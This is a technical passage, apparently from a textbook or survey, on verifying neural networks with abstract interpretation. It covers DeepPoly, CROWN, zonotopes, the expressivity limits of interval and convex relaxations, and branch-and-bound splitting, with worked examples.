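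For the example network, the affine upper bounds are

a ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 and b ≤ −0.5x + 0.5.

The margin over rival 1 subtracts both neurons, so only their upper bounds matter:

1.5 − a − b ≥ 1.5 − (0.5x + 0.5) − (−0.5x + 0.5) = 0.5.

The margin over rival 2 adds a, which requires a lower bound a ≥ λx:

1.25 + a − b ≥ 1.25 + λx − (−0.5x + 0.5) = 0.75 + (λ + 0.5)x.

This is smallest at x = −1, where it equals 0.25 − λ. With λ = 0, the two bounds are 0.5 and 0.25, which are the true minima and certify the label. With λ = 1, the second bound drops to −0.75. The two triangles have equal areas here, and DeepPoly's rule for ties selects λ = 0, so the proof succeeds.

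Back-substitution takes most of the method's computation. Suppose the widest layer has n neurons and the network has L layers. Moving one neuron's bound back through one layer takes up to n² multiplications, so reaching the input takes on the order of n²L. Doing this for all the neurons takes on the order of n³L², so doubling the width of every layer can multiply the work by eight. A user can reduce the work by stopping the substitution at an intermediate layer and using the stored intervals there.

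Singh and colleagues found DeepPoly more precise than AI2, Fast-Lin and DeepZ in their experiments. They report that DeepZ in particular can lose a great deal of precision when perturbations are large. DeepPoly also proved a label stable under rotation in the experiment described earlier.

### CROWN and adjustable slopes

Huan Zhang and co-authors derived the same kind of bounds in 2018 without using abstract interpretation. They posed the problem as minimising a margin, and their method, CROWN, quickly computes a lower bound on that minimum. It places a lower and an upper line around each activation and passes the margin's coefficients backwards through the network to the input, which is the same calculation as back-substitution. Researchers in abstract interpretation describe this calculation as an abstract domain with sound layer rules.

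CROWN-IBP, a faster variant, computes the bounds l and u for hidden neurons with boxes and runs the backward pass only from the final layer. This avoids most of the substitutions, but the looser bounds move the lines further from each activation.

Singh and colleagues prove that the lower line y ≥ λx is sound for every λ from 0 to 1. A verifier can therefore adjust each neuron's slope to raise the final bound, rather than choosing between 0 and 1 by area. α-CROWN does this with gradient ascent, the same kind of procedure that trains networks. In the example, the bound on the second margin is 0.25 − λ, so a search that starts at λ = 1 moves the slope towards 0, and the proof succeeds as soon as λ falls below 0.25. The search can stop at any time because every slope it tries gives a valid bound.

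Tuning also lets the verifier use different slopes for each margin. The best slope for a neuron can depend on the margin, but DeepPoly's area rule sets the same slope regardless of which margin is being checked.

### No single order of precision

Shrinking the example network's perturbation set slightly, from [−1, 1] to [−0.9, 1], is enough to change the ranking. The first neuron now has l = −0.9 and u = 1. Since u exceeds −l, DeepPoly's area rule switches the lower bound on a from a ≥ 0 to a ≥ x. At x = −0.9 this allows a to be −0.9, and the proof fails. The table gives each method's lower bounds on both margins.

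| method | rival 1 on [−1, 1] | rival 2 on [−1, 1] | rival 1 on [−0.9, 1] | rival 2 on [−0.9, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boxes | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.4 | 0.35 |
| DeepZ | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.5 | −0.12 |
| linear bounds, lower slope 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| linear bounds, lower slope 1 | 0.5 | −0.75 | 0.5 | −0.55 |
| DeepPoly's area rule | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.55 |
| true minimum | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

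On [−1, 1], DeepPoly's bound on each margin is at least as tight as those from the other two domains. On the smaller set, its bound on the second margin is the loosest of the three, while the box bound is exact. So DeepPoly, like a zonotope verifier, can certify a label on one set and fail to certify it on a smaller set inside it.

DeepPoly's triangle has a smaller area than DeepZ's parallelogram for the first neuron on [−0.9, 1], but a smaller enclosure of one neuron doesn't guarantee a better bound on a margin. The area counts all points equally, while the bound depends only on the worst one.

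The ranking also varies in larger models. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) reports tests on models that process a document one token at a time, where an attacker may replace words with synonyms. On several models trained with boxes, boxes certified between 38.5% and 59% of the documents, while CROWN-IBP certified between 9% and 48%. Training with boxes favours boxes, but the result still shows that adding affine relations does not always help. Zonotopes did not consistently beat boxes in these models either.

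*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) found that CROWN did better than boxes on small transformers but worse on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. The experiment tested properties of attention heads inside the model, not its output, so it did not measure label stability in GPT-2. A practical response to all these reversals is to compute several kinds of bound and keep the best for each neuron and margin, as the example network suggested for boxes and DeepZ.

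### Other activations

The same constructions work for activations other than ReLU. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ), rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. DeepZ again uses a parallelogram. Its bottom edge passes through the left end of the graph, (l, σ(l)), and its top edge through the right end, (u, σ(u)). Both edges have the same slope, which is the smaller of the sigmoid's slopes at those two points. The sigmoid is at least that steep everywhere on [l, u], so its graph stays between the two edges.

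For l = −1 and u = 1, the sigmoid rises from about 0.269 to 0.731, and its slope at both ends is about 0.197. The two lines are only 0.069 apart, while the interval of possible outputs is 0.462 wide. The gap for a ReLU on the same range is 0.5, so by this measure the sigmoid is much easier to enclose. DeepPoly can tighten the bounds further where the curve bends in only one direction. If the whole range is positive, for example, the curve bends downwards, and the straight line between its ends serves as the lower bound.

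*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a general form of this rule to carry zonotopes through language models. For each activation, the method finds a linear approximation and adds an interval large enough to cover the error.

For max pooling, DeepPoly checks whether one input's lower bound exceeds the upper bounds of all the others. If so, the output equals that input. Otherwise, DeepPoly uses the input with the highest lower bound as the affine lower bound, and the highest upper bound of any input as a constant upper bound. With two inputs in [0, 2] and [1, 3], the output is at least the second input and at most 3. The upper bound contains no neuron variables, so later layers can't cancel it against other terms.

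### Attention

Attention, the operation by which a transformer lets each word draw on information from others, causes more trouble because it multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. Affine bounds for a product follow from a little algebra. If x ≥ l_x and y ≥ l_y, then (x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0, which rearranges to

xy ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y.

If y is also at most u_y, then (x − l_x)(u_y − y) ≥ 0 gives an upper bound in the same way. For x and y between 0 and 1, the two bounds are 0 ≤ xy ≤ x. At x = y = 0.5, they allow any value from 0 to 0.5, though the product is 0.25.

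Attention also uses softmax, which exponentiates a list of scores and divides each exponential by their total, so that the outputs are positive and add up to 1. The errors in enclosing the exponentials, the total and the division accumulate. Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025), in *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation*, say that ordinary zonotopes can't express softmax precisely enough.

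One remedy is a constrained zonotope, which adds linear constraints on the noise symbols. Every ReLU satisfies y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, so a verifier can add both constraints to DeepZ's parallelogram. In the example network, a ≥ 0 removes the point a = −0.5, b = 1 that kept DeepZ from certifying the label. The bounds then become 0.5 and 0.25, so a single constrained zonotope certifies the label. However, finding a minimum now requires solving a linear program, whereas an ordinary zonotope only requires adding up the absolute values of the coefficients.

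Winninger and colleagues study hybrid constrained zonotopes, which add symbols that can take only the values −1 and 1. These symbols can describe sets that aren't convex. In the example network, one such symbol describes the true pairs exactly. One of its values forces b to be 0 while a ranges over [0, 1], and the other forces a to be 0 while b ranges over [0, 1]. With many such symbols, exact bounds require a mixed-integer solver, whose running time can grow exponentially. To make the domain practical for larger models, Winninger and colleagues use Lagrangian duality, a standard way to bound an optimisation problem without solving it exactly.

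A richer shape can help with attention. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, the zonotope variant certified 47.9% of 480 properties of attention heads in GPT-2's second layer at a radius of 0.001, while CROWN certified 0.2%. Other groups are working on the same problem. Ladner and colleagues list papers by the NeuralSAT team, including work on a constrained abstract domain called CLAD and on ZonoGPT, a domain intended for large GPT models.

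### Thirteen million neurons

For years, DeepPoly's cubic complexity prevented its use on the largest image classifiers. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, extended it to larger networks without changing its bounds. (The first author is Avaljot Singh; Gagandeep Singh, who led the work on DeepZ and DeepPoly, is the last author.) Their system, Scepter, separates computation that depends only on a network's architecture from computation that depends on its weights and inputs.

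Suppose that in a small convolutional network, each output is a weighted sum of three neighbouring ReLU neurons, and each ReLU neuron receives a weighted sum of three neighbouring inputs. Back-substitution begins with three coefficients per output. These are the same for every output at this point, so the program can store them once.

Passing through the ReLU layer multiplies each coefficient by its neuron's slope. Each output still has three coefficients, but they now differ between outputs and must be stored separately. Passing through the first convolution spreads them over five neighbouring inputs, because the three groups of three overlap. The pattern of three, three and five coefficients is the same for every image and every set of weights, and only their values change.

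Ordinary implementations work out this pattern during the analysis and repeat the work for each image. The main processor selects how to store the next result and which operation to use, and the graphics processor, which does the arithmetic, often has to wait for it. Scepter works out the whole sequence once per architecture and generates a program that contains the numerical operations in order. A user can then run that program on other images and on other networks with the same architecture.

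Some existing programs also decide which neurons to substitute next by checking which coefficients are nonzero, so the choice depends on the coefficients' values. Scepter follows the connections in the architecture instead. It sometimes substitutes a neuron whose coefficient is zero, which takes a little time but leaves the bound unchanged. Singh and colleagues prove that the generated program computes the same bounds as the original in exact arithmetic, though rounding on a real machine may make them differ.

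They tested 44 networks on a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. On the networks that both programs completed, Scepter ran DeepPoly 5.69 times as fast on average as auto_LiRPA, a widely used library, and 6.57 times as fast as GPUPoly, an earlier version for graphics processors. The largest network on which any earlier implementation finished DeepPoly was a ResNet34 with about 968,000 neurons. Scepter also finished on ResNet50 and VGG-16. Its times per image show what affine relations cost:

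| network | neurons | boxes | CROWN-IBP | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 558,080 | 0.08 s | 0.09 s | 20.7 s | 8.0 s |
| ResNet34 | 967,680 | 0.12 s | 0.13 s | not completed | 45 s |
| ResNet50 | 2,940,928 | 0.13 s | 0.16 s | not completed | 190 s |
| VGG-16 | 13,555,712 | 2.4 s | 2.4 s | not completed | 909 s |

CROWN-IBP is almost as fast as boxes because it substitutes backwards only from the output. DeepPoly also substitutes backwards from the hidden layers, and on VGG-16 it takes nearly 400 times as long.

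A run counts as complete once it has computed the bounds, even if a margin's lower bound is negative and the label is therefore unproven. Singh and colleagues write that Scepter "certifies both" of the largest networks, and that the verifier α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on ResNet50 and out of time on VGG-16. But the comparison measures completed runs and speed, not the share of images certified.

The certificates would cover very little even if every image had one. The radius was 4 × 10⁻⁵ for ResNet50 and 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ for VGG-16. On a scale from 0 to 1, an ordinary image file stores each colour intensity in steps of 1/255, or about 0.0039. The VGG-16 radius is about a fiftieth of one step, so the perturbation set contains no other image that such a file could store. A certificate at this radius could still cover tiny numerical differences that arise when a program resizes or normalises an image,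 but not a visible change.

The extra speed did produce useful proofs on a different problem. Singh and colleagues tested 80 stability properties of a neural network that controls a quadrotor drone, with a limit of 25 seconds for each. Their verifier used branch and bound, which divides the input region and analyses the parts separately. It settled 12 of the properties in time when auto_LiRPA computed the DeepPoly bounds, and all 80, each within 19 seconds, when Scepter computed them. The additional 68 were all proofs. Unlike VGG-16, this network was small enough for Scepter to analyse a median of 6.27 million parts of the input region per second.

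## Which true properties can an abstract domain never prove?

Scepter computes DeepPoly's bounds faster but doesn't tighten them. We can tighten them by changing the domain, or by keeping the domain and replacing the network with one that computes the same scores in steps that are easier to analyse. So we can ask both how loose a domain is on a given network and whether any network for the same task would have exact bounds.

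The answers can differ, because the bounds depend on how a network computes its function. Take the function that equals 1 for x ≤ 0, falls along 1 − x until x = 1, and equals 0 from there on. Two small networks compute it:

- 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1);
- ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

For x in [0, 2], the true outputs fill [0, 1]. In the first network, boxes bound the two ReLU outputs by [0, 2] and [0, 1] and treat them as independent, which gives [−1, 2]. In the second, the inner ReLU's output lies in [0, 2], so the outer ReLU's input lies in [−1, 1] and its output in [0, 1], which is exact. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) uses a similar pair of networks for this function. On [0, 1], boxes give [0, 1.5] for one and [0, 1] for the other.

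Adding a ReLU also lets boxes certify label L for the example network on [−1, 1], where they failed before. The new neuron, c = ReLU(1 − a − b), sits in a further layer, and rival 1's score changes from a + b to 1 − c. The two scores are equal for x in [−1, 1] because a + b never exceeds 1 there. The margin over rival 1 is now 0.5 + c. Since c is never negative, boxes bound this margin below by 0.5, its true minimum. The other margin keeps its lower bound of 0.25, so boxes certify L.

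This certificate covers the new network. To apply it to the old one, we would have to prove that the two agree on [−1, 1]. That requires knowing that a + b never exceeds 1, which we couldn't prove with boxes.

### How close boxes can come

Baader and colleagues prove that for every continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and every error δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose box bounds over every box B of inputs lie within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f over B. The classical universal approximation theorem guarantees only a network whose output is close to f at each point.

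Their construction cuts the graph of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and builds a subnetwork for each slice. The subnetwork outputs 1 where f is well above the slice and 0 where f is well below it, and the full network sums these outputs, each multiplied by δ/2. Clipping with an outer ReLU, as in the second small network above, keeps the box bounds of every subnetwork within [0, 1]. On a box B, the subnetworks for slices well below the minimum of f output exactly 1, and those for slices well above the maximum output exactly 0. Only two slices at each end can add error, so each bound is off by at most δ.

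Baader and colleagues conclude that for any trained classifier there is an equally accurate one that box analysis can certify wherever a complete verifier could certify the original. For a finite set of test images, this follows from choosing δ small enough compared with the margins. If training doesn't find such a network, either the chosen architecture is too small or the optimiser has failed.

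The construction itself is far too large to use. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended the theorem to most activations in use, including the sigmoid, and shrank the building blocks, each of which detects whether the input lies in a particular box on a grid. For m inputs, a block needs 4m + 2 ReLU neurons instead of the original 10m − 3, so an image of 784 pixels needs 3,138 neurons per block instead of 7,837. But a grid that divides each pixel's range into only two parts already has 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶.

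Smaller networks may exist, but Wang and colleagues show that no efficient method can produce them in general unless P = NP. Suppose a fast program could turn any network with outputs between 0 and 1 into one whose box bounds were within δ of the original's true range. Running box analysis once on the new network would then estimate the original's largest output to within δ. Wang and colleagues encode a logical formula as a network whose largest output is above 1/2 + δ if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, and at most 1/2 − δ otherwise. The estimate would therefore be above 1/2 exactly when the formula can be satisfied, and deciding whether it can is NP-hard. This argument works for every δ below 1/2. At δ = 1/2 the task is trivial, because 1/2 is always close enough for both bounds.

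The result rules out a fast translator that works for all networks, but training could still find an easily analysed network directly. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) cites a proof that training with box bounds reaches a global optimum with high probability when the network is wide enough.

### Three points on a line

In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) found a classification task for which box analysis cannot give complete proofs, whichever ReLU network performs it. The network has one input and one output, whose sign is the label. The output should be negative at −2 and 2 and positive at 0.

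Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so intervals of radius ε around them are disjoint when ε is below 1. Mirman and colleagues call a network completely provable if box analysis proves the right sign on all three intervals for every ε below 1. They prove that no single feedforward ReLU network, whatever its size or depth, is completely provable for these three points.

Even a small network can have a true property that boxes cannot prove. With the two ReLU neurons of the example network, 1 − a − b equals 1 − |x|, which is positive between −1 and 1 and negative beyond. Over [−ε, ε], boxes give a lower bound of only 1 − 2ε, so the proof for x = 0 fails when ε is 0.5 or more, even though the property holds for every ε below 1.

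Mirman and colleagues illustrate the difficulty by passing the intervals L = [−3, −1], M = [−1, 1] and R = [1, 3] through another network that classifies robustly. Partway through, two of the boxes overlap, although the network's actual values do not. At the output, the box for each interval is [−1, 1], so box analysis cannot prove the output's sign for any of them.

Other weights can reduce the overlap but can't remove it. The output has to be negative inside L and positive inside M, so by continuity it is 0 at their shared endpoint, −1, and likewise at 1. Mirman and colleagues prove that whenever a network gives both ends of an interval the same output, box analysis already includes that output for some smaller interval strictly inside it. Here that output is 0, and box analysis also includes it for any interval containing the smaller one, so there is some ε below 1 at which boxes can't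 exclude 0 on [−ε, ε].

In the network 1 − a − b, the input −1 gives (a, b) = (0, 1) and the input 1 gives (1, 0). In both cases a + b = 1, so the output is 0. The midpoint (0.5, 0.5) also gives 0, but no input produces it. For x in [−0.5, 0.5], boxes let a and b range over [0, 0.5] independently, and the midpoint is a corner of that square. The computed outputs therefore already include 0 at ε = 0.5. The general proof shows, one basic operation at a time, that every ReLU network behaves this way.

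This is consistent with the universal approximation theorem. For radii up to 0.9, the function 1 − |x| is at least 0.1 on the middle interval and at most −0.1 on the outer ones, so a network with δ = 0.05 has box bounds of the right sign on all of them. For radii up to 0.99, δ = 0.005 is enough. As the radius approaches 1, the true minimum on the middle interval approaches 0, so no single positive δ is small enough for every radius below 1. Each network therefore fails at some radius below 1, but we can choose a network that fails only at radii as close to 1 as we like.

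Mirman and colleagues offer the theorem as an explanation for the large gap in accuracy between certified and ordinary networks. It supports that explanation only weakly, because it applies only to tasks that require proofs at radii arbitrarily close to the largest possible radius, which is half the distance between differently labelled points. The theorem does not rule out box proofs at 99% of that radius.

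The theorem also depends on the activation. If a neuron computed |x| directly, boxes could bound 1 − |x| exactly. Mirman and colleagues note that the theorem does not cover activations that, like |x|, both fall and rise. In their preliminary experiments, however, such activations made neither training nor proving easier.

For networks with one hidden layer, there is a limit that doesn't rely on radii close to 1. It concerns the points 2, 4, 6 and so on, with labels alternating between −1 and 1. The network must output exactly the right label at each point, and interval analysis must prove that the output keeps the same sign within a distance α of the point. No network with one hidden layer can meet both requirements for ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, where the brackets mean rounding up. With α = 0.5, nine points are already too many, even though the intervals around them leave half of the line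 between the points free.

This happens because the output must climb or drop by 2 between neighbouring points, so its slope changes by at least 2 at every turn. These changes come from neurons switching on or off. A neuron that switches on as x grows stays on for all larger x, and one that switches on as x falls stays on for all smaller x. So at one end of the row, many neurons are active together, with large slopes that cancel in the true output. Boxes don't record that these neurons share an input, so they add the sizes of the slopes rather than letting them cancel. With enough points, the computed interval around the last point includes 0.

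A network with one hidden layer can still classify all these intervals correctly, so the unprovable properties are true. Deeper networks can make them provable, since the universal approximation theorem applies to any number of points when α is fixed below 1.

### One triangle per neuron

Boxes discard every relation between neurons, so these limits might disappear for shapes that keep some of those relations. For each unstable ReLU, DeepPoly uses only one of two linear lower bounds. The triangle relaxation keeps both, so it encloses the ReLU as tightly as a convex shape can.

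A verifier can write the triangle's three inequalities for every unstable neuron and pass them all to a linear-programming solver. No method that encloses each ReLU separately in a convex shape can compute tighter bounds, because every such shape contains the triangle.

In 2019, Hadi Salman and co-authors called this limit the convex relaxation barrier. They brought boxes, DeepPoly and the triangle into one framework and tested a wide range of networks, according to *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023). Even with the triangle, a substantial gap remained between the lower and upper bounds on the share of images with stable, correct labels.

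Those experiments measured looseness on given networks. Baader, Müller and colleagues instead ask which functions some ReLU network can compute in such a way that the analysis is exact on every box of inputs. They consider continuous piecewise linear functions, the kind that ReLU networks compute. For functions of one input, the answers are:

| enclosure | functions that only rise or only fall | convex functions | all functions |
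|---|---|---|---|
| boxes | yes | no | no |
| linear bounds, lower slope always 0 or always 1 | yes | yes | open in 2023 |
| triangles | yes | yes | open in 2023 |
| all neurons of a layer together | yes | yes | yes |

Boxes can handle a rising function because it is a sum of rising steps. A pair of nested ReLUs computes each step exactly, as in ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)). All the steps reach their lowest values at the same end of an interval, so adding their bounds loses no precision. Boxes fail for a convex function such as |x|, for the reason shown in the three-point task.

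Whether linear bounds can prove that |x| ≥ 0 can depend on how the network computes |x|. Let a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), so that a + b and −x + 2a both equal |x|. With the lower slope fixed at 0, the analysis uses a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0. On [−1, 1], this gives the exact lower bound of 0 for a + b, but only −1 for −x + 2a, because −x is −1 at x = 1. The triangle relaxation also includes a ≥ x, so −x + 2a is at least x as well as at least −x, and its lower bound is also 0.

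This difference grows quickly with the number of creases. A convex function with ten creases can be written with ten ReLUs, each opening to the left or to the right, which gives 1,024 networks. Triangles are exact for all of them. With the lower slope fixed at 0, Baader, Müller and colleagues find that only one arrangement of this general type is exact. They suggest that a larger choice of networks could help training, but the count alone doesn't establish that.

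With two inputs, even triangles fail on a very simple function, max(x, y). One network computes it as y + ReLU(x − y). On the unit square, x − y ranges over [−1, 1], so the triangle's upper line gives

y + ReLU(x − y) ≤ y + 0.5(x − y) + 0.5 = 0.5x + 0.5y + 0.5.

At x = y = 1 this is 1.5, while the true maximum is 1.

Baader, Müller and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network for max(x, y) has exact triangle bounds on every box. They choose a region around a point on the line x = y, small enough that every neuron that switches inside it does so exactly on that line. In that region, they can replace the whole network with a single-ReLU formula without loosening the triangle bounds. The formula has to be y + ReLU(x − y), whose triangle bounds are not exact. A simpler method does give exact bounds on any box. Since max(x, y) never decreases when an input grows, it can be evaluated at the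 box's lower-left and upper-right corners.

### Grouping the neurons of a layer

The triangle gives a bound of 1.5 because it relates ReLU(x − y) only to its own input, x − y. On the unit square, ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y also holds, and adding y to both sides gives the exact bound of 1. Methods that allow such inequalities, which link several neurons in a layer, are called multi-neuron relaxations.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, study the strongest possible convex relaxation that works layer by layer. It starts from a convex set of inputs to a layer, pairs every input with the layer's output, and takes the smallest convex set that contains all the pairs. This takes too much computation for large networks, but if it cannot prove a property, no other layer-by-layer convex method can either.

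Such properties exist, as a small network shows. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each range over [−1, 1], and its first layer computes

p = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and q = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

The output is |p − 1| + |q − 1|, with each absolute value built from two further ReLUs. If p and q are both positive, then p + q = −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1, so the output is 2 − (p + q), which is at least 1. If either is 0, its term is 1, so the output is again at least 1. The true minimum is therefore 1.

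The input (−1, −1) gives (p, q) = (2, 0), and (−1, 1) gives (0, 2). A convex set that contains both pairs also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the output would be 0. No input produces this pair, but constraints on later layers can't exclude it, because it is a valid input to those layers. The analysis therefore can't prove a lower bound above 0. If a margin were this output minus 0.5, its true minimum would be 0.5, but no layer-by-layer convex method could prove it positive. Precision is lost between layers, as it was when composing the best box rules. Scaling up the final weights can make the error arbitrarily large.

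Constraints can also span several layers. If they span the whole network, the bounds are exact. Mao and colleagues prove that no smaller fixed fraction of the depth is enough for all networks. They insert layers that pass their inputs on unchanged, until no group of constraints reaches from the part that produces p and q to the part that uses them. Counting affine steps and ReLUs separately, the small network has five layers. Once it is padded to 60, constraints that span 90% of the depth no longer give exact bounds. A verifier could delete these idle layers, so the theorem rules out a general guarantee but doesn't identify a common obstacle in practice. The incompleteness results extend to sigmoid and tanh networks, and the team has formalised its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

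Mao and colleagues give two ways to restore exactness. One is to split the input set into parts whose images stay convex from layer to layer. In the small network, three parts are enough: one where p is 0, one where q is 0, and one where both ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged.

The other is to add a clipping step to the network. If m and M are the true minimum and maximum of an output z over the input set, the new output is

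m + ReLU(z − m) − ReLU(z − M).

This leaves every true output unchanged, and the strongest layerwise relaxation can prove that the result stays between m and M. But building the step requires knowing m and M, which the verifier is meant to compute. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the construction impractical, but value it as a proof that suitable networks exist.

They also say that single-neuron relaxations can't achieve this, which needs qualifying. For one fixed input set, a similar step works even in the box domain, as it did for neuron c in the example network. But the impossibility proof for max(x, y) concerns exact bounds on every input box. Grouping neurons gives such bounds for y + ReLU(x − y), while the triangle relaxation can't give them for any network that computes max(x, y).

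### Exact bounds and useful bounds

Inexact bounds can still certify a label. No ReLU network that computes the example network's first margin, 1.5 − |x|, has exact box bounds on every interval. But on [−r, r], boxes give lower bounds of 1.5 − 2r on this margin and 1.25 − r on the other. Both bounds are positive when r is below 0.75, so boxes certify L at every such radius. At r = 0.5, for example, the bound on the first margin is 0.5, while its true minimum is 1. The label is stable at every radius below 1.25, so boxes fail to certify it only at radii from 0.75 up to 1.25.

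For the same reason, we can't deduce from these theorems what share of ordinary test images a domain will certify. That share depends on how the trained network's margins compare with the precision the domain loses on each image. The ranking in the table also doesn't predict which domain is best to train with. Baader, Müller and colleagues report that the leading methods for training certifiable networks in 2023 all used boxes, the least expressive of the domains they compared.

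An upper limit on the loss of precision would be more informative here than a proof that some loss is unavoidable. *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity* (Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues, 2026) derives such limits for programs in general. Its condition compares chosen properties, such as the interval that contains a number, instead of raw values, and requires the distance between the properties of two outputs to be at most k times the distance between the properties of the inputs. If a program meets this condition for one abstraction and an analysis uses another, the analysis loses at most k times the largest distance between an input and its approximation, measured through the first abstraction.

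Campion and colleagues connect the condition to machine learning through the case k = 0, in which the chosen property of the output doesn't change. This implies robustness at every radius, so it is much stronger than a certificate that the label is stable at one radius. Their rules for proving the condition apply to programs built from assignments, tests, choices and loops. A trained classifier could be written as such a program, but if the constants multiply from layer to layer, as ordinary Lipschitz bounds do, the bound for a deep network may be too large to be useful.

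## How does splitting settle what the analysis leaves undecided?

The limits in the previous section apply to a single pass over the whole perturbation set. Boxes cannot prove that 1 − |x| is positive on [−ε, ε] once ε reaches 0.5. But if we cut the interval at 0 and analyse each half separately, they give the exact lower bound, 1 − ε, on both. Branch and bound automates such cuts. It repeats four steps, starting with the whole perturbation set as the only part on its list:

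1. Take a part from the list and bound the margins over it with boxes, zonotopes or linear bounds.
2. If every lower bound is positive, the part is finished.
3. If not, search the part for a counterexample. If there is one, the property is false and the search ends.
4. Otherwise, split the part in two and add both pieces to the list.

When the list is empty, every input lies in some finished part, so the label is stable on the whole set. This argument needs only sound bounds, so step 1 can use any method from the earlier sections. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) writes the algorithm as a loop around an interchangeable approximate verifier. *Closing the Loop* (2026) notes that a graphics processor can bound many parts at once because they don't depend on one another.

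For the example network, one cut at x = 0 is enough, even with plain boxes:

| range of x | range of a | range of b | margin over rival 1 | margin over rival 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | at least −0.5 | at least 0.25 |
| [−1, 0] | 0 | [0, 1] | at least 0.5 | at least 0.25 |
| [0, 1] | [0, 1] | 0 | at least 0.5 | at least 1.25 |

The corner a = b = 1, which made the first proof fail, is in neither half. The cut doesn't have to fall on the crease. If we cut at 0.3 instead, the left part allows a = 0.3 together with b = 1, and the first margin is still at least 0.2. Any cut strictly between −0.5 and 0.5 gives a proof.

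### The same idea in program analysis

Program analysers lose precision in a similar way when two branches of a program meet. Suppose a program sets a variable s to −1 if x is negative and to 1 otherwise. An interval analysis that merges the branches gets [−1, 1] for s. If the program later divides by s, the analysis can't rule out a division by zero, because the interval includes 0. It can rule this out if it records which branch the program took and keeps the two cases separate until after the division.

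Rival and Mauborgne turned this into a general method in *The Trace Partitioning Abstract Domain* and built it into Astrée, a program analyser that configures the partition automatically. A trace is the history of one run of the program, and the method groups traces by features such as the branch taken. A ReLU is a branch too, so fixing the sign of its input is a form of trace partitioning. AI2 also kept cases apart, using sets of zonotopes, but merged them when there were too many. Branch and bound never merges cases and splits only those it hasn't settled. An unlucky choice of splits makes it slower but no less precise.

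### Cutting inputs or fixing neurons

A verifier can split a part by cutting the range of one input, as above, or by treating the positive and negative cases of an unstable neuron separately. Cutting input ranges works well when there are few inputs. Halving each of the five inputs of a collision-avoidance network gives 32 boxes, but halving each pixel of a 784-pixel digit gives 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) found that input splitting scales poorly to perception networks for this reason. In the competition report by Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT's team says that the tool splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

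Input splitting can also go on forever. Suppose a margin equals |x − 1/3| for x in [0, 1], so there is a tie only at x = 1/3. However often we halve the interval, 1/3 is never an endpoint, so some part always contains it and has a lower bound of 0. The search ends only if we happen to try exactly 1/3 in step 3. When the true minimum is above zero, splitting always ends, because box bounds approach the true values as the parts shrink.

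Neuron splitting always ends because a network has finitely many neurons. Once every ReLU has a fixed sign, the network is affine, as in the first section, so a linear program can find the exact minimum of each margin over the inputs that produce those signs. *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations* (2021) proves that for a network with one hidden layer of n neurons, dividing the inputs into 2ⁿ parts according to which neurons are active removes all the relaxation error. *PREMAP* (2024), which measures what share of an input region leads to a given output, proves that its method is complete with neuron splitting but only sound with input splitting.

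Completeness can require checking every sign pattern of the unstable neurons. Fifty unstable neurons have 2⁵⁰ patterns, about 10¹⁵. Checking them all would take more than five years, even at the 6.27 million parts per second that Scepter reached on a small drone controller.

The search usually examines far fewer cases than there are sign patterns. It stops splitting as soon as the bounds are good enough, and one split often determines the sign of other neurons' inputs. In the example network, if the first neuron is fixed to x ≥ 0, the second receives −x ≤ 0 and returns zero. Of the two neurons' four sign patterns, only two occur at more than a single point. With a single input and one hidden layer, n neurons switch on or off at no more than n points, which divide the interval into at most n + 1 pieces.

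The amount of splitting needed depends on how the network computes its scores as well as on the scores themselves. If a neuron's value z always lies in [1, 3], its ReLU is stable and needs no split. But the network could also compute z as 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z), which has two unstable neurons. ReluSplitter, one of the 2026 competition benchmarks, rewrites existing networks in this way, so that stable neurons become unstable while the outputs stay the same. Verifiers then have to prove the old properties again.

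The order of the splits also affects how long verification takes. *Parallelization Techniques* gives an example in which splitting one neuron leaves subproblems that take 10 and 300 seconds, while splitting another leaves subproblems that take 150 and 160. Both total 310 seconds, but with two processors the first choice takes 300 seconds and the second takes 160. More often, a bad choice leaves the bounds almost as loose as before. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) treats the choice of neuron as decisive for how quickly a solver finishes.

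A common rule, BaBSR, quickly estimates how much each split would raise the lower bound and picks the split with the highest estimate. Filtered Smart Branching uses that estimate to shortlist a few splits, then computes actual bounds for each and picks the best. *Learning to Split* (2025) trains the rule by reinforcement learning.

### Making linear bounds respect a split

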